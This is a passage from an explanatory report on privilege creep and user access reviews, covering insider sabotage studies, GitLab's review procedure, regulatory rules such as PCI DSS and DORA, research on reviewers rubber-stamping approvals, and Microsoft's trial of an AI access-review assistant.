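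There is a little evidence about people who changed jobs. A demotion or transfer set off about 13% of the attacks, compared with 47% for the loss of a job. Of the insiders hired as system administrators, 12%, or about three people, attacked while still employed, even though their employers had reduced their access as least privilege requires. After a demotion, one lead developer wiped his company laptop, which held the company's only copy of the source code for an important application. The company needed several months to recover the code from him. Removing his rights on the company's servers wouldn't have protected the code on his laptop.

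These percentages don't describe insiders in general. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news databases, court databases and Secret Service files, so they mostly missed incidents that employers handled quietly. Formal criminal charges followed in 90% of the cases. They warn that the sample may not represent unreported incidents. The sample is also heavily technical, with 63% of the organizations in information and telecommunications and 86% of the insiders in technical jobs. Those insiders would have known more ways back in than most employees.

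The choice of sabotage cases matters even more. The researchers left out insiders whose main aim was money or the theft of information, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the remaining cases. People who want revenge on an employer have often just lost their jobs, which raises the share of former employees. An earlier study in the same project, covering 23 incidents in banking and finance, included insiders who were after money. According to Bauer and colleagues, 78% of those incidents involved authorized users with active accounts. Someone who wants to steal from a bank has good reason to stay employed there. An organization mainly worried about fraud would therefore gain less from closing former employees' accounts than the sabotage figures suggest.

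Losses were also usually smaller than in the famous cases. In the sabotage study, 42% of the organizations lost $20,000 or less, and about 11% lost more than $1 million.

### Current staff using the access their jobs gave them

Some of the sabotage cases involved current employees who had an obvious reason to be in the system. A graphic artist had built his company's website at its request. A few months later, the company president told him that he faced suspension for absenteeism, and that same day he connected from outside and deleted material from the site. Whether he still needed this access is unclear. If it was left over from the original project, this is the closest of these cases to privilege creep, but a quarterly review would have caught it only if it had fallen between the end of the project and that conversation. Suspending his access before telling him would have protected the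 site more reliably.

A city employee who was passed over for promotion to finance director deleted files from his own computer and a coworker's the day before the new director started. He presumably needed access to the files on his own computer, but his access to the coworker's computer may have been too broad. City officials and the lead detective disagreed about whether the city had recovered all the files. The city let him resign, and nobody filed criminal charges.

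Bribery depends on access that someone already has. In the 2025 breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which affected 69,461 customers, outsiders bribed customer support agents. Support agents need to see customers' accounts to help them, so the access wasn't left over from a job change or departure, and a manager asked whether an agent still needed it would reasonably have said yes. An employer can still question how broad the access is, for example whether an agent should be able to open the records of customers who haven't asked for help, or hundreds of records in a day. A review doesn't cover this if the only options are to keep or revoke the whole right.

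### Microsoft's old test account

Outsiders can also exploit access that an organization has forgotten. In the Microsoft breach disclosed in 2024, attackers got in through what *The Data Enclave Advantage* calls a "legacy, non-production test tenant account". A tenant is an organization's separate area in a cloud service, and this one was for testing. The account had access to an OAuth application, which is software authorized to act on other systems without a user's password. That application had much wider permissions than the account. The attackers used it to create their own applications and then read corporate mailboxes.

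*The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper by a company that sells an alternative to standing access, calls the breach a textbook example of privilege creep. It says in one place that the account had built up elevated privileges over time, but elsewhere it describes the account as low-privilege and says the application had the elevated permissions. It doesn't say when any of these privileges were granted, so the application's permissions may have been too broad from the start. The paper applies the same label to a breach at the software company Retool, where a deceived employee's account had excessive privileges, but again gives no dates.

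Either way, the account and the application's permissions had remained usable long enough for someone to find them. Closing the account when the testing ended would have removed this way in. A quarterly or annual review might also have had time to find it, because an old test account can stay open for years, whether or not an employee leaves. But a review in which managers check only their current staff's access would have missed the account if it had no listed owner. A review of the account alone might also have missed the danger, because the wide permissions belonged to the application.

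## The case for lifecycle processes and periodic reviews

Employees don't complain about having too much access, so an organization that waits for complaints will remove very little. Regulators, auditors and the staff who manage access in large companies conclude that every removal needs a triggering event and a named person responsible for carrying it out. They also expect some removals to fail because a message gets lost or a manager isn't sure what to do, so they want periodic reviews to find the access that remains. With this process and periodic reviews in place, the consultant in the sabotage study, whose administrator account still worked after his contract ended, would have had his access checked at least twice.

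On this view, a review can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose job changes at a company leave behind 100 excess rights every quarter. Without reviews, the company has 2,000 after five years. If each quarterly review finds 30% of the excess rights present, the number left after a review levels off at about 233. But this assumes that reviewers are as likely to find an old excess right as a new one. If 70% of the excess rights have names so obscure that reviewers never question them, 1,400 remain after five years.

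### From the personnel record to each application

American federal agencies call the joiner-mover-leaver process identity lifecycle management, and GSA's *Modernize your identity management process through ILM* (2022) treats the two terms as equivalent. The Federal CISO Council's *Identity Lifecycle Management Playbook* (2022), which a working group revised in March 2026, describes how agencies can automate the process. The playbook is advice, not binding policy, and it doesn't cover how to manage administrators with the widest powers.

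The process starts in the personnel system, which the council wants agencies to treat as the authoritative source on who works for them. When someone joins, the agency checks their identity, creates their accounts and gives them the minimum rights for their role. It enters this in a master user record, a central store that links each person to their accounts, rights, training and means of logging in. The agency needs this record when the person leaves, because it can only close the accounts it knows about.

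If the clerk resigned from a company with such a system, her access would end roughly like this:

1. The human resources department enters her last day in the personnel system.
2. On that day, identity software reads the entry and finds all her accounts in the master user record.
3. The software disables her main login and instructs each connected application to close her account. For any application it can't control, it sends a task to a named administrator.
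4. The administrator closes the account and confirms this, and the software updates the record.

Each step can fail. A contractor may not appear in the personnel system, so SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls for federal systems, requires organizations to make outside providers report when staff with accounts transfer or leave. An account may also have no link to a current person. The council calls this an orphan account, and a search of the clerk's record would not find it. Even a successful removal may take effect late. NIST notes that someone who has just left a user group may keep the group's access to a file until they next try to open it.

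Some of NIST's other controls address failures that appeared in the sabotage cases. NIST requires organizations to have a process for changing shared passwords when someone leaves the group that uses them, which most employers in that study had not done. It also suggests that organizations consider disabling some people's accounts before telling them they are being dismissed. It warns that in large organizations, not everyone who needs to know about a departure hears of it in time, so it offers automatic notices as an optional addition.

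### Why moves are harder than departures

A leaver needs no access, but someone who understands both jobs has to judge which rights a mover still needs. The two jobs may also overlap, as they did during the six weeks when the clerk was still entering suppliers for her old team. The personnel system recorded her move on the day it took effect, but it didn't record the end of the overlap, when her old rights should have been removed. Software that acts only on personnel records would either have removed those rights too early, leaving her old team without anyone to enter suppliers, or never have removed them.

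By the end of the six weeks, neither manager had much reason to act. Her old manager knew what the supplier rights were for, but no longer supervised her and could still ask her for help on a busy day if she kept them. Her new manager was responsible for her but might not have recognized rights in a system the payments team didn't use. Each could reasonably have assumed the other would deal with the rights.

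The Federal CISO Council recommends adjusting a mover's rights to match the new role, automating this as much as possible. This works if the role describes everything the person does, which it doesn't during a handover. A company could allow for handovers by removing the old rights on the day of the move, except those a manager asks to keep, and recording an end date and a responsible person for each exception. The clerk would then have kept her three supplier rights for six weeks instead of a year and a half.

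NIST mentions the more drastic option of closing a mover's accounts and opening new ones. The clerk would then have started in payments with only the rights the company gave her for that job. If it forgot one she needed, she would have noticed and asked for it, so the error would have been one that people report. But she would also have lost access to records from her old job that she might still need, and NIST says the organization may have to restore that access.

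A job change can also trigger a review. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, describes reviews as a "detective control" that organizations run periodically or after an event such as a reorganization or a change of position. It also recommends differential reviews, which concentrate on what has changed since the last review to reduce the reviewers' work. A company that uses differential reviews has to count a new job as a change. The clerk's supplier rights stayed the same when she moved, so comparing her rights before and after would not have flagged them.

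### How a review works at GitLab

The software company GitLab publishes its internal handbook online. The handbook's *Access Review Procedure* sets out what happens at each stage of a review and what evidence staff must keep.

The scope comes first. GitLab ranks its systems in tiers and reviews those in the top two tiers that fall under its compliance and regulatory programs. It compares accounts with the staff list to find leavers, and separately reviews whether current staff should have the rights they hold:

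| Systems | Check for leavers' accounts | Review of privileged users' rights | Review of all users' rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Quarterly | Quarterly | Annually |
| Tier 2 | Quarterly | Annually, with everyone else's | Annually |
| Applications in scope for Sarbanes-Oxley | Not listed separately | Quarterly | Quarterly |

For tier 3 systems, GitLab only encourages owners to check once a year for people who have left the company. An employee who changes roles within the company could therefore keep access to one of these systems indefinitely without breaking the review schedule.

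The check for leavers needs little judgment, because software compares each system's accounts with the list of active staff in the personnel system. For current staff, GitLab assigns the review to the system's owner, the employee's manager or both, depending on how many users there are and what access they have. The owner should know which roles and departments need the system, while the manager knows what the employee actually does. KuppingerCole recommends adding resource owners to managers' reviews only selectively, because asking every reviewer about all access would overburden them.

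GitLab wants the reviewer to see each account's user, level of access, creation date and last use, where the system can supply them. Whoever produces the list must also show how they did it, for example with the database query and a row count, because a reviewer can't question an account that is missing from the list. The suggested fields don't include when each right was granted or when the employee last changed jobs. A reviewer looking at the clerk's account would see when the company created it, but not that her right to approve payments dated from her previous job.

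GitLab's rule for doubtful cases is the most useful part of the procedure. If a reviewer flags an employee's access for removal, or can't verify that it is appropriate, GitLab asks the employee's manager, who has seven calendar days to respond. GitLab removes the access if the manager agrees the employee doesn't need it, or if the manager and the reviewer can't agree in time. If leaving the access in place for a week would be too risky, GitLab removes it immediately and the employee can request it again.

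Suppose that on 1 June, after the clerk's move to reporting, the owner of the payment application flags her right to approve payments. Her manager in reporting has until 8 June to explain why she needs it. If the manager is still unsure by then, GitLab removes the right, whereas many companies would leave it in place.

The seven days start only if somebody raises a doubt about the clerk's access, not if the reviewer simply confirms it. GitLab has a separate process for reviewers who don't respond. Reviewers have ten business days to finish, with automated reminders that also go to their manager two days before the deadline. On the last day, unfinished reviews go to the chief information security officer. GitLab says it will then remove "identified access", but doesn't make clear whether this includes rights that nobody has looked at.

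The compliance team that runs the review can't remove access itself. It opens a task for the system's owner or the IT department, who make the change and then have to prove it with something like a screenshot or an updated user list. A screenshot showing that the clerk had left the payment approver role would not show her direct grant, but an updated list of everyone able to approve payments, by any route, would.

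GitLab may also carry out a "lookback", a check on whether anyone misused the access before it was removed. For a leaver, staff can often just confirm that the last login came before the departure date. The clerk logs in every day for legitimate reasons, so someone would have to look at the suppliers she had created and the payments she had approved since changing jobs. GitLab doesn't always require a lookback. One example it gives is a transfer between departments whose duties don't conflict, where the employee kept helping the old team for a while. If the manager and the system's owner disagree about whether to do a lookback, GitLab does it.

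The whole review should finish within a month of the list's export, so that the data don't go stale. Removals, proof and lookbacks must also be complete before the quarter ends. GitLab warns that an auditor would probably regard a late review as ineffective, even if the reviewers had identified all the access to remove.

### What the rules require

The main rules agree that somebody must remove unneeded access, but they differ on how quickly and how often anyone must check.

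| Rule | When someone leaves | When someone moves | Periodic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Disable access within a period the organization sets | Confirm which access the person still needs | Review accounts as often as the organization decides |
| PCI DSS 4 | Revoke access immediately | Keep access appropriate to the job | Review user accounts and rights at least every six months |
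| DORA technical standards | Withdraw rights without undue delay | Withdraw rights that are no longer necessary without undue delay | Update rights at least yearly, or every six months for critical systems |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | No wording on access | No wording on access | No wording on access reviews |

NIST lets each organization set the time limits. Its account management control also requires organizations to notify the people who manage accounts when a user leaves or transfers, or when someone's need for information changes, but organizations choose that deadline too. One that allowed 90 days could technically comply. Other bodies sometimes set the limits themselves. The version for American criminal justice systems that myctrl.tools reproduces requires notice within one day and account reviews at least annually. The one-day limit applies to the notice, not to removing the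 access.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, is an industry standard rather than a law, and applies to organizations that handle payment card data. Requirement 7.2.4, as quoted by Microsoft, calls for a review of all user accounts and their privileges, including those of outside vendors, at least every six months. The organization must deal with any inappropriate access it finds, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. According to myctrl.tools, the requirement was a best practice until it became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

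The standard explains this requirement with much the same reasoning as the start of this section. According to the copy of the text in SECURITM's *Requirement 7*, the review can catch leavers whom the organization missed when they left, and rights that remained after a job change. The six-month cycle doesn't replace the separate duty to revoke leavers' access immediately, which WithPCI lists as requirement 8.2.5. For accounts that applications and systems use, the organization instead sets the review frequency through a risk analysis, according to the testing instructions that WithPCI reproduces.

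The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, applies to banks and other financial companies. Its technical standards are the clearest statement of the regulators' position. Companies must assign responsibility for granting, reviewing and revoking access, and must manage every account from creation to termination. They must withdraw access without undue delay when employment ends or the access is no longer necessary, so a job change can trigger removal, as a departure does. They must also prevent combinations of rights that someone could use to get around controls, as the clerk could.

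The standards require an "update of access rights where changes are necessary" at least once a year for most systems and every six months for those supporting critical or important functions. A company can hardly know which changes are necessary without some kind of review, and the same article requires it to say who is responsible for reviewing. However, the standards don't explicitly require a manager to confirm each right in a campaign.

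Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is more often misunderstood. The US Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires the management of listed companies to assess each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. It doesn't mention user accounts or access reviews.

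Access reviews give auditors evidence that a company's controls were in place. A company may claim, for example, that no employee can both create a supplier and pay it. The auditor will want evidence that this was true throughout the year, not only on the day of the audit, and a series of signed reviews is a convenient way to provide it. GitLab's quarterly reviews of applications in scope for Sarbanes-Oxley are its own way of meeting this demand. The act itself does not require quarterly access reviews, even if a company tells its managers that it does.

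### What reviews offer besides removal

Supporters also claim benefits that are not measured by counting revoked rights, though the evidence for them varies a good deal. GitLab lists finding dormant accounts, confirming that people who have left no longer have access, and keeping customers' trust, but gives no measurements.

The evidence for access reviews is strongest for finding accounts that belong to no current employee. The Homeland Security audits found many of these accounts, and a routine review can do the same by comparing accounts with departure records. The Missouri Office of Administration requires state agencies to look for inactive, idle and orphaned accounts when they review access. This benefit comes mostly from comparing two lists, though, which doesn't require a manager to judge hundreds of access rights.

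The case for using reviews to find segregation-of-duties conflicts is weaker. A review that lists all of a person's rights together could reveal the clerk's conflict between approving payments and correcting the ledger. But many reviews cover one system at a time, and each system's owner may see nothing wrong with the clerk's access there. GitLab's procedure does call for a lookback when a review uncovers a role that conflicts with someone's access in other systems. It is unknown how many such conflicts reviewers find.

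Reviews clearly improve accountability in the sense that they leave a record. If the clerk later commits fraud, her employer can see who confirmed her access and when. A review can also reveal that an employee has no supervisor. During the time Kerviel had no direct manager, a review with deadlines and reminders like GitLab's would have gone unanswered and reached someone more senior. That person might have appointed a temporary supervisor, or might just have confirmed his access. But a signature doesn't prove that having to sign makes managers judge access more carefully.

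Deterrence is the most speculative of these benefits. An employee who expects a lookback might hesitate to use old access, but no published study seems to test this. Saboteurs who want revenge may not care much about a later review, and a careful insider like Kerviel may just stop before a check if its date is predictable.

Critics are partly right that reviews mainly produce evidence of compliance. In *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, a dissertation on identity and access management, Kern (2026) writes that regulation often drives access reviews and that they take considerable effort for limited effect. He attributes this to their scale and frequency, reviewers' lack of knowledge, exceptional cases and human error. He is not arguing that companies should give them up, since much of his research is about making them work better. The Homeland Security audits also show that written controls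 don't ensure access is removed, because the agencies had them and many leavers still kept their access.

But the demand for evidence has practical effects. An audit deadline means someone is waiting for access to be removed, when otherwise nobody would be. The demand for evidence also protects the administrator who removes the access, because under a rule like GitLab's they can point out that the manager had a week to object. And because auditors want proof, someone has to check that the access is really gone, which catches some failed removals that a company without auditors might never notice.

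The objection is stronger for the rights that reviewers confirm. An auditor can check from the records that a review took place on time, covered every account and led to the removals the reviewers asked for. But the auditor can't tell from those records whether the clerk needed the rights her manager approved. To find that out, the auditor would have to learn what the clerk's job involves and judge each right again.

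## The case that reviewers approve almost everything

An auditor who can't tell whether the clerk needed the access her manager approved also can't tell whether the manager thought about it. Critics suspect that many managers approve access without thinking. A column in SecurityWeek, a trade publication, complains that companies let managers "mindlessly approve access for everyone", and that some review tools disable the "select all" button just to slow this down. The most detailed published data on reviewers' decisions come from a single company, where reviewers revoked 1.2% of the access rights on their lists.

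### A quarterly review at a large European company

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll et al., 2021) uses the results of a company-wide access review. The company has more than 15,000 employees and must hold such reviews regularly to comply with regulations. In this quarterly review, 855 reviewers had to decide whether 10,891 employees should keep their permissions in 13 applications.

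| Decision | Number of rights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoke | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |
| **Total** | **71,464** | **100%** |

The average reviewer had 84 rights to check and revoked one. Reviewers left nearly four times as many rights undecided as they revoked. The paper attributes such gaps to causes such as illness and technical problems, but doesn't report what the company did about the undecided rights.

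Careful reviewers can also have a low revocation rate. The researchers expected mostly approvals, because most permissions in a company are correct. Reviewers may also have removed the obvious excess in the previous quarter's campaign. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, explains that when companies granted access by hand, reviews commonly found former employees' accounts and rights from old positions. Software that adjusts access from personnel records now prevents some of these errors, so reviewers have less to find. At a company where only 1.2% of rights were excess, reviewers who revoked 1.2% could have found all of them. Somebody has to check the approvals to learn whether a low rate reflects correct permissions or careless reviews.

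### How the researchers looked for wrong approvals

Nobody had a list of correct answers for the 71,464 decisions. Researchers face a similar problem in crowd labelling, where large numbers of people sort data by hand, for example by classifying pictures of galaxies. There, several people usually label the same picture, and the majority answer serves as a check on each of them. In an access review, usually only one person decides about each right. Groll and his colleagues therefore adapted a method that estimates what the other reviewers would have decided:

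1. The software trains a small model on each reviewer's decisions. The model learns to predict "keep" or "remove" from attributes of the employee and the permission, such as the employee's job title.
2. For each right that a reviewer approved, the models of all the other reviewers vote on whether to keep it.
3. The software gives each vote a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher if the reviewer behind that model decided many similar cases.
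4. It divides the weight of the "keep" votes by the weight of all votes, and flags the approval as suspicious if the result is below a chosen threshold.

The researchers added the weights after a first attempt failed. Almost all the training data were approvals, so the models predicted "keep" for nearly everything. A model trained on marketing staff in one application would predict "keep" for a developer in another.

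For example, the software might check a manager's approval of the clerk's old right to approve payments. Two models based on finance managers, each with a weight of 0.9, vote to remove the right. A third finance manager's model, with a weight of 0.8, and a warehouse manager's model, with a weight of 0.2, vote to keep it. The weighted share of votes to keep it is (0.8 + 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2), or about 0.36. This is below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers used in their final test, so the software would flag the approval.

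That test covered 34,744 approvals in one large application. The software flagged 33 of them, and the researchers, working with experts from the company and an IT security firm, confirmed that 30 were wrong. In one case, a manager had marked most of two employees' rights for removal because both had left during the past month. A system administrator who didn't know they had left had approved their other four rights. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

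The 30 errors can't be used to estimate how many approvals were wrong. The researchers chose a strict threshold to give the experts a short list to examine, and they don't report checking a random sample of the other 34,711 approvals. The method also learns from the reviewers' habits, so it can find a reviewer who decides differently from colleagues but not a mistake that they all make. If every manager approves leftover supplier rights, for example, the software won't flag them. The study shows that reviewers approved some access they should have revoked, including access for people who had left, but not whether they did so in dozens of cases or in thousands.

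### An experiment where the right answers were known

Baumer and colleagues could count every mistake in their user study because they had written the access policy themselves. They sort all possible rights into a confusion matrix, a table that compares what people hold with what they should hold:

| | Person holds the right | Person doesn't hold the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy says they should** | Needed right (true positive, TP) | Missing right (false negative, FN) |
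| **Policy says they should not** | Excess right (false positive, FP) | Correctly withheld right (true negative, TN) |

A review that can only revoke rights moves them from the left column to the right column. Revoking an excess right corrects an error, while revoking a needed one creates a missing right. The excess share, FP / (TP + FP), is not enough to judge a review, because a reviewer could bring the number of excess rights to zero by revoking everything. The researchers therefore calculate balanced accuracy too, the average of two percentages: the share of needed rights that people hold, TP / (TP + FN), and the share of unneeded rights that they don't hold, TN / (TN + FP). By their definition, a review should lower the excess share without lowering balanced accuracy.

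The clerk holds all nine rights in her table, four needed and five excess, so her balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%. Revoking the five excess rights would raise it to 100%. Revoking all nine would leave it at 50%, because she would have no excess access but could not do her job.

The 102 participants came from a German university, and most were studying business informatics and had a background in IT security. Each played the manager of a marketing department with teams for graphic design, social media and events, and reviewed the same 160 rights, of which 80 were needed and 80 were excess. A one-page description of the teams' work gave enough information to decide every case correctly, with some thought. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the review software, which preselected "accept" for every right, "reject" for every right, or no answer.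 Participants could change any answer.

On average, participants reduced the share of rights that were excess from 50% to 21.6% and raised balanced accuracy from 87.2% to 91.2%. All but three improved the department's access. The average participant revoked about 70 rights, and the published averages imply that about 61 of these were excess and 9 were needed. Participants therefore found roughly 76% of the excess, taking about eight seconds per right.

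| Answer selected in advance | Average time | Rights revoked | Excess share afterwards | Balanced accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% | 92.3% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% | 89.4% |

The number of revocations differed significantly between the groups, but the quality of the results did not. Preselecting "reject" mostly made people revoke more rights of both kinds. Based on the averages, people in that group each revoked about five more excess rights and about five more needed ones than people with no preselected answers. The paper says that the "reject" group revoked fewer excess rights, because excess rights made up a slightly higher average share of the rights it kept. But that figure is an average of each participant's own percentage, and one participant in the group rejected all 160 rights,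 so no percentage can be calculated for that person. With 34 people per group, the study also had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a modest difference in quality.

Participants helped by preselected answers also reported less frustration and mental effort, which may matter to a company that needs managers to finish their reviews. Time spent was a poor guide to quality, except for the six people who finished within six minutes. Their average balanced accuracy was 77.1%, worse than if they had revoked nothing. Participants judged their own performance fairly realistically. The researchers suggest that companies ask reviewers to rate their own work, because companies have no answer key to measure balanced accuracy against.

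Real reviewers probably do worse than the students did, because the students had a clear description of everyone's work and no colleagues to annoy. The researchers' ties to the software's maker are less of a concern here, because the main result about quality does little to promote the feature they tested.

The most artificial part of the experiment is that half of the rights were excess. The researchers' ten experts estimated a share of 22.8%. If reviewers at a company with that share made mistakes at the students' rates, then out of every 1,000 rights they would revoke 174 of the 228 excess ones and 89 of the 772 needed ones. About a third of all revocations would be mistakes, compared with 13% in the experiment. In a campaign as large as the European company's, reviewers would revoke more than 6,000 needed rights every quarter. A company would not put up with that for long, and its managers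 can probably guess that.

### Why reviewers prefer to approve

Reviewers have the same reason as administrators to be cautious about revoking access, because a wrong revocation brings a complaint while a wrong approval goes unnoticed. Baumer and colleagues point out that a manager who wrongly revokes a right is solely responsible, while one who wrongly approves it shares the responsibility with everyone who approved it before. A revocation also goes against the interests of the person who loses access, often someone the manager works with every day. A manager who approves everything is therefore acting sensibly from his own point of view.

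Blame can't be the whole explanation. The students faced no blame, and half the rights were excess, yet the group without preselected answers accepted 57.8% of them. Baumer and colleagues think the reason may be status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are. They had told participants that the rights already existed and that rejecting one would take it away. Status quo bias would also explain why preselecting "accept" made so little difference, since people were already inclined to accept.

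Reviewers also have practical difficulties. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about how they carry out reviews and identified five challenges:

- **Scale.** Large organizations have too many users and rights for reviewers to consider each one carefully.
- **Technical complexity.** The names and descriptions of rights often mean little to a manager. Baumer and colleagues call this challenge "lack of knowledge".
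- **Frequency.** Reviews keep coming back, and they aren't part of a manager's main job.
- **Human error.** People make mistakes when they decide many cases by hand.
- **Exceptional cases.** An employee covering for a colleague on leave, for example, may rightly hold access that looks wrong.

A related thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* (Jaferian), draws on a field study of 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49. The interviews support the explanation that reviewers lack information, but they don't measure how many wrong approvals each difficulty causes.

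Frequent reviews can make the other problems worse. Baumer and colleagues, citing the interview study, report that some organizations that need only one review a year hold one every quarter, in case too few managers take part in some of them. Each manager then gets more requests and has more reason to hurry. One expert Baumer and colleagues interviewed had tried to slow reviewers down by requiring a written note for each right, but one reviewer typed question marks into every note. Another said that some employees set up email filters for reminders and never look at the filtered messages.

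The number of rights to review may be a smaller part of the problem than critics assume, at least for the average reviewer. Reviewers at the European company averaged 84 rights each, about half as many as the students had. At the students' speed, reviewing 84 rights would take less than 12 minutes. Some reviewers surely had far more, but for many, not having a one-page description like the students' may have been a bigger problem than lack of time.

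### How long a leftover right lasts

Baumer and colleagues compare the 1.2% revocation rate with their experts' estimate that 22.8% of rights are excess. If both figures applied to the same company, 228 of every 1,000 rights would be excess and reviewers would revoke 12. Even if all 12 revocations were correct, the review would remove only 12 of the 228 excess rights, or 5.3%.

From this, one can work out how long a leftover right would last. Let T be the time between reviews and q the chance that a review removes a given leftover right. The employee's need for the right can end at any point between two reviews, so the next review comes after T/2 on average. It takes 1/q reviews on average to remove the right, which adds 1/q − 1 further intervals after the first review. The average duration is therefore:

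T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

When q is 5.3% (12/228), 1/q is 19 and the right lasts an average of 18.5 intervals. The table compares this rate with the earlier illustrative 30% and the students' 76%.

| Chance that a review removes the right | Average duration in intervals | Reviews every quarter | Reviews every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 18.5 | 4.6 years | 18.5 years |
| 30% | 2.8 | 8.5 months | 2.8 years |
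| 76% | 0.8 | 2.4 months | 9.7 months |

If each quarterly review removed 5.3% of leftover rights, about a third would remain after five years. Many employees leave their company sooner than that, so their departure would often end the access before a review did.

The figure of 18.5 intervals is illustrative because it combines a 22.8% estimate for organizations in general with the 1.2% from one company's campaign. Nobody measured the excess share at that company. If it was only 5%, the same revocations could have removed up to 24% of the excess, and a leftover right would last about 11 months with quarterly reviews.

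The two figures also come from overlapping groups of researchers. Kern (2026) includes both papers in his dissertation and coauthored the experiment. This doesn't make either figure wrong, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The formula also assumes that q is the same for every right and every review. A reviewer may remove a right with an obvious name at the first review and never question an obscure one. An average of 18.5 intervals could then combine many rights that last a few months with others that last an entire career. Repeated reviews could also change q, since a manager who has approved a right six times may hardly look at it the seventh time.

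Companies can still use the formula to compare improvements. With q at 5.3%, switching from yearly to quarterly reviews cuts the average duration to a quarter of what it was, but quadruples the work. If more frequent reviews make managers more careless, q falls and some of the benefit disappears. Raising q from 5.3% to 30% cuts the average duration to less than a sixth with the same number of reviews.

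### Smaller reviews and better information

People who want to keep reviews respond to the low revocation rate by proposing changes to what reviewers see. The most modest is to ask fewer questions at a time. Baumer and colleagues suggest splitting a review into meaningful groups, such as the rights in one application, the most critical rights, or the rights affected by a known change. A manager can then sometimes make one decision instead of thirty, such as removing all access for someone who has left. The experts expected grouping to help with all five challenges, though some noted that creating sensible groups takes extra work. Differential reviews would also shorten the list, if they included rights that nobody has reviewed before.

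Highlighting unusual access rights would direct reviewers' attention without hiding the rest. One expert said that managers want to decide carefully but have too many rights to review, and that they could give proper attention to the highlighted ones alone. Another warned that the benefit depends entirely on the quality of the highlighting. If software highlights the wrong rights, it draws attention away from the dangerous ones, and the manager may approve the rest faster than before.

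Usage data would help most with access that nobody uses. A manager who sees that an employee hasn't opened an application for a year has a good reason to ask about it. For an active employee like the clerk, whose log pointed to the wrong rights, a reviewer also needs to see which job each right was for, when it was granted and when the employee last changed jobs.

Jaferian and colleagues tested whether better presentation helps. They had concluded from interviews that a reviewer needs to understand the users, their jobs, their access and the history of the access policy. They designed an interface called AuthzMap around these needs and compared it with two commercial review systems in a study with 340 participants. (The thesis reports 430, with no explanation for the difference.) AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks. It made decisions more accurate in one task and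 less accurate in another.

AuthzMap and the preselected answers both saved effort without clearly improving decisions. That is useful if managers spend the saved time thinking about difficult cases, but if they just finish sooner, the company gets the same approvals with less work. Neither study tested smaller reviews in a real company, so the case for them rests mainly on expert judgment.

### Relying on a machine's recommendation

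Software could go further and recommend an answer for each right. The danger is that a manager who used to approve everything will now accept every recommendation. Baumer and colleagues examined this with data they already had. Since 80 rights were needed and 80 were excess, preselecting "accept" was correct for half the decisions and preselecting "reject" for the other half. They combined the decisions where the preselected answer was correct into a hypothetical "best advice" group, and those where it was wrong into a "worst advice" group.

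| | Excess share | Balanced accuracy | Mistakes out of 160 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 50.0% | 87.2% | 80 |
| Best advice | 17.8% | 93.1% | 23 |
| Worst advice | 23.8% | 88.5% | 34 |

The published averages imply that bad advice led to about 11 more mistakes than good advice, so reviewers did rely on it to some extent. But they corrected most of the wrong answers, and their results were still better than no review. They also overruled some correct answers, and even with perfect advice they left about 16 excess rights in place and revoked about 7 that people needed.

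This is less reassuring about blind reliance than it looks. In the experiment, each participant saw the same answer selected for all 160 rights, so it was fairly obvious that the software knew nothing about the individual cases. People would trust a system more if its answers varied, came with plausible reasons, and were right nine times out of ten. They might then check it less often and miss more of its errors. The experts also worried that preselected answers, if set wrongly, could produce the same mistake across an entire review, whereas managers working alone would at least make different mistakes.

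Recommendations also make it less clear who is responsible. Baumer and colleagues argue that an ordinary review makes managers answer for more decisions than they can understand. When managers simply adopt the software's recommendations, whoever designed them shares the responsibility, but the company's records would still show only the manager's approval.

Microsoft tried a commercial version of this idea. Bawa (2025), in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, announced an AI assistant for access reviews and admitted that reviews are "often a checkbox exercise" that leads to rubber-stamping. The announcement describes a finance manager at an invented company who dreads reviews until the assistant helps her finish one with confidence. It gives no figures on whether reviewers made better decisions.

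According to the product's documentation, Microsoft's *Access Review Agent*, fixed scoring rules recommended approving or denying each right, and a language model then explained the recommendation and answered the reviewer's questions in a chat. The reviewer made the final decision. The scores depended on whether the person had signed in, whether the account was active, whether the person's employment had ended, and how closely they were connected to others with the same access. They also depended on earlier review decisions, past access requests where available, and whether the system had processed a job change for the person in the previous 30 days.

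These signals would have identified most leavers, but probably not the clerk, who was employed and signed in every day. She legitimately kept her supplier rights for six weeks after her first move, so the 30 days had passed by the time those rights became excess. Her previous manager's approvals might have counted in favor of keeping them, though Microsoft doesn't say how the scoring used earlier decisions.

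The assistant could handle no more than 35 decisions per review, and it didn't cover the administrator roles in Microsoft's own identity and cloud systems. Microsoft announced that, after customer feedback, it would not release the product generally and would end the trial version on 27 March 2026. It planned to apply what it had learned to its ordinary access reviews. Microsoft published neither the feedback nor any measure of the recommendations' accuracy, so the decision doesn't show that the recommendations were bad.

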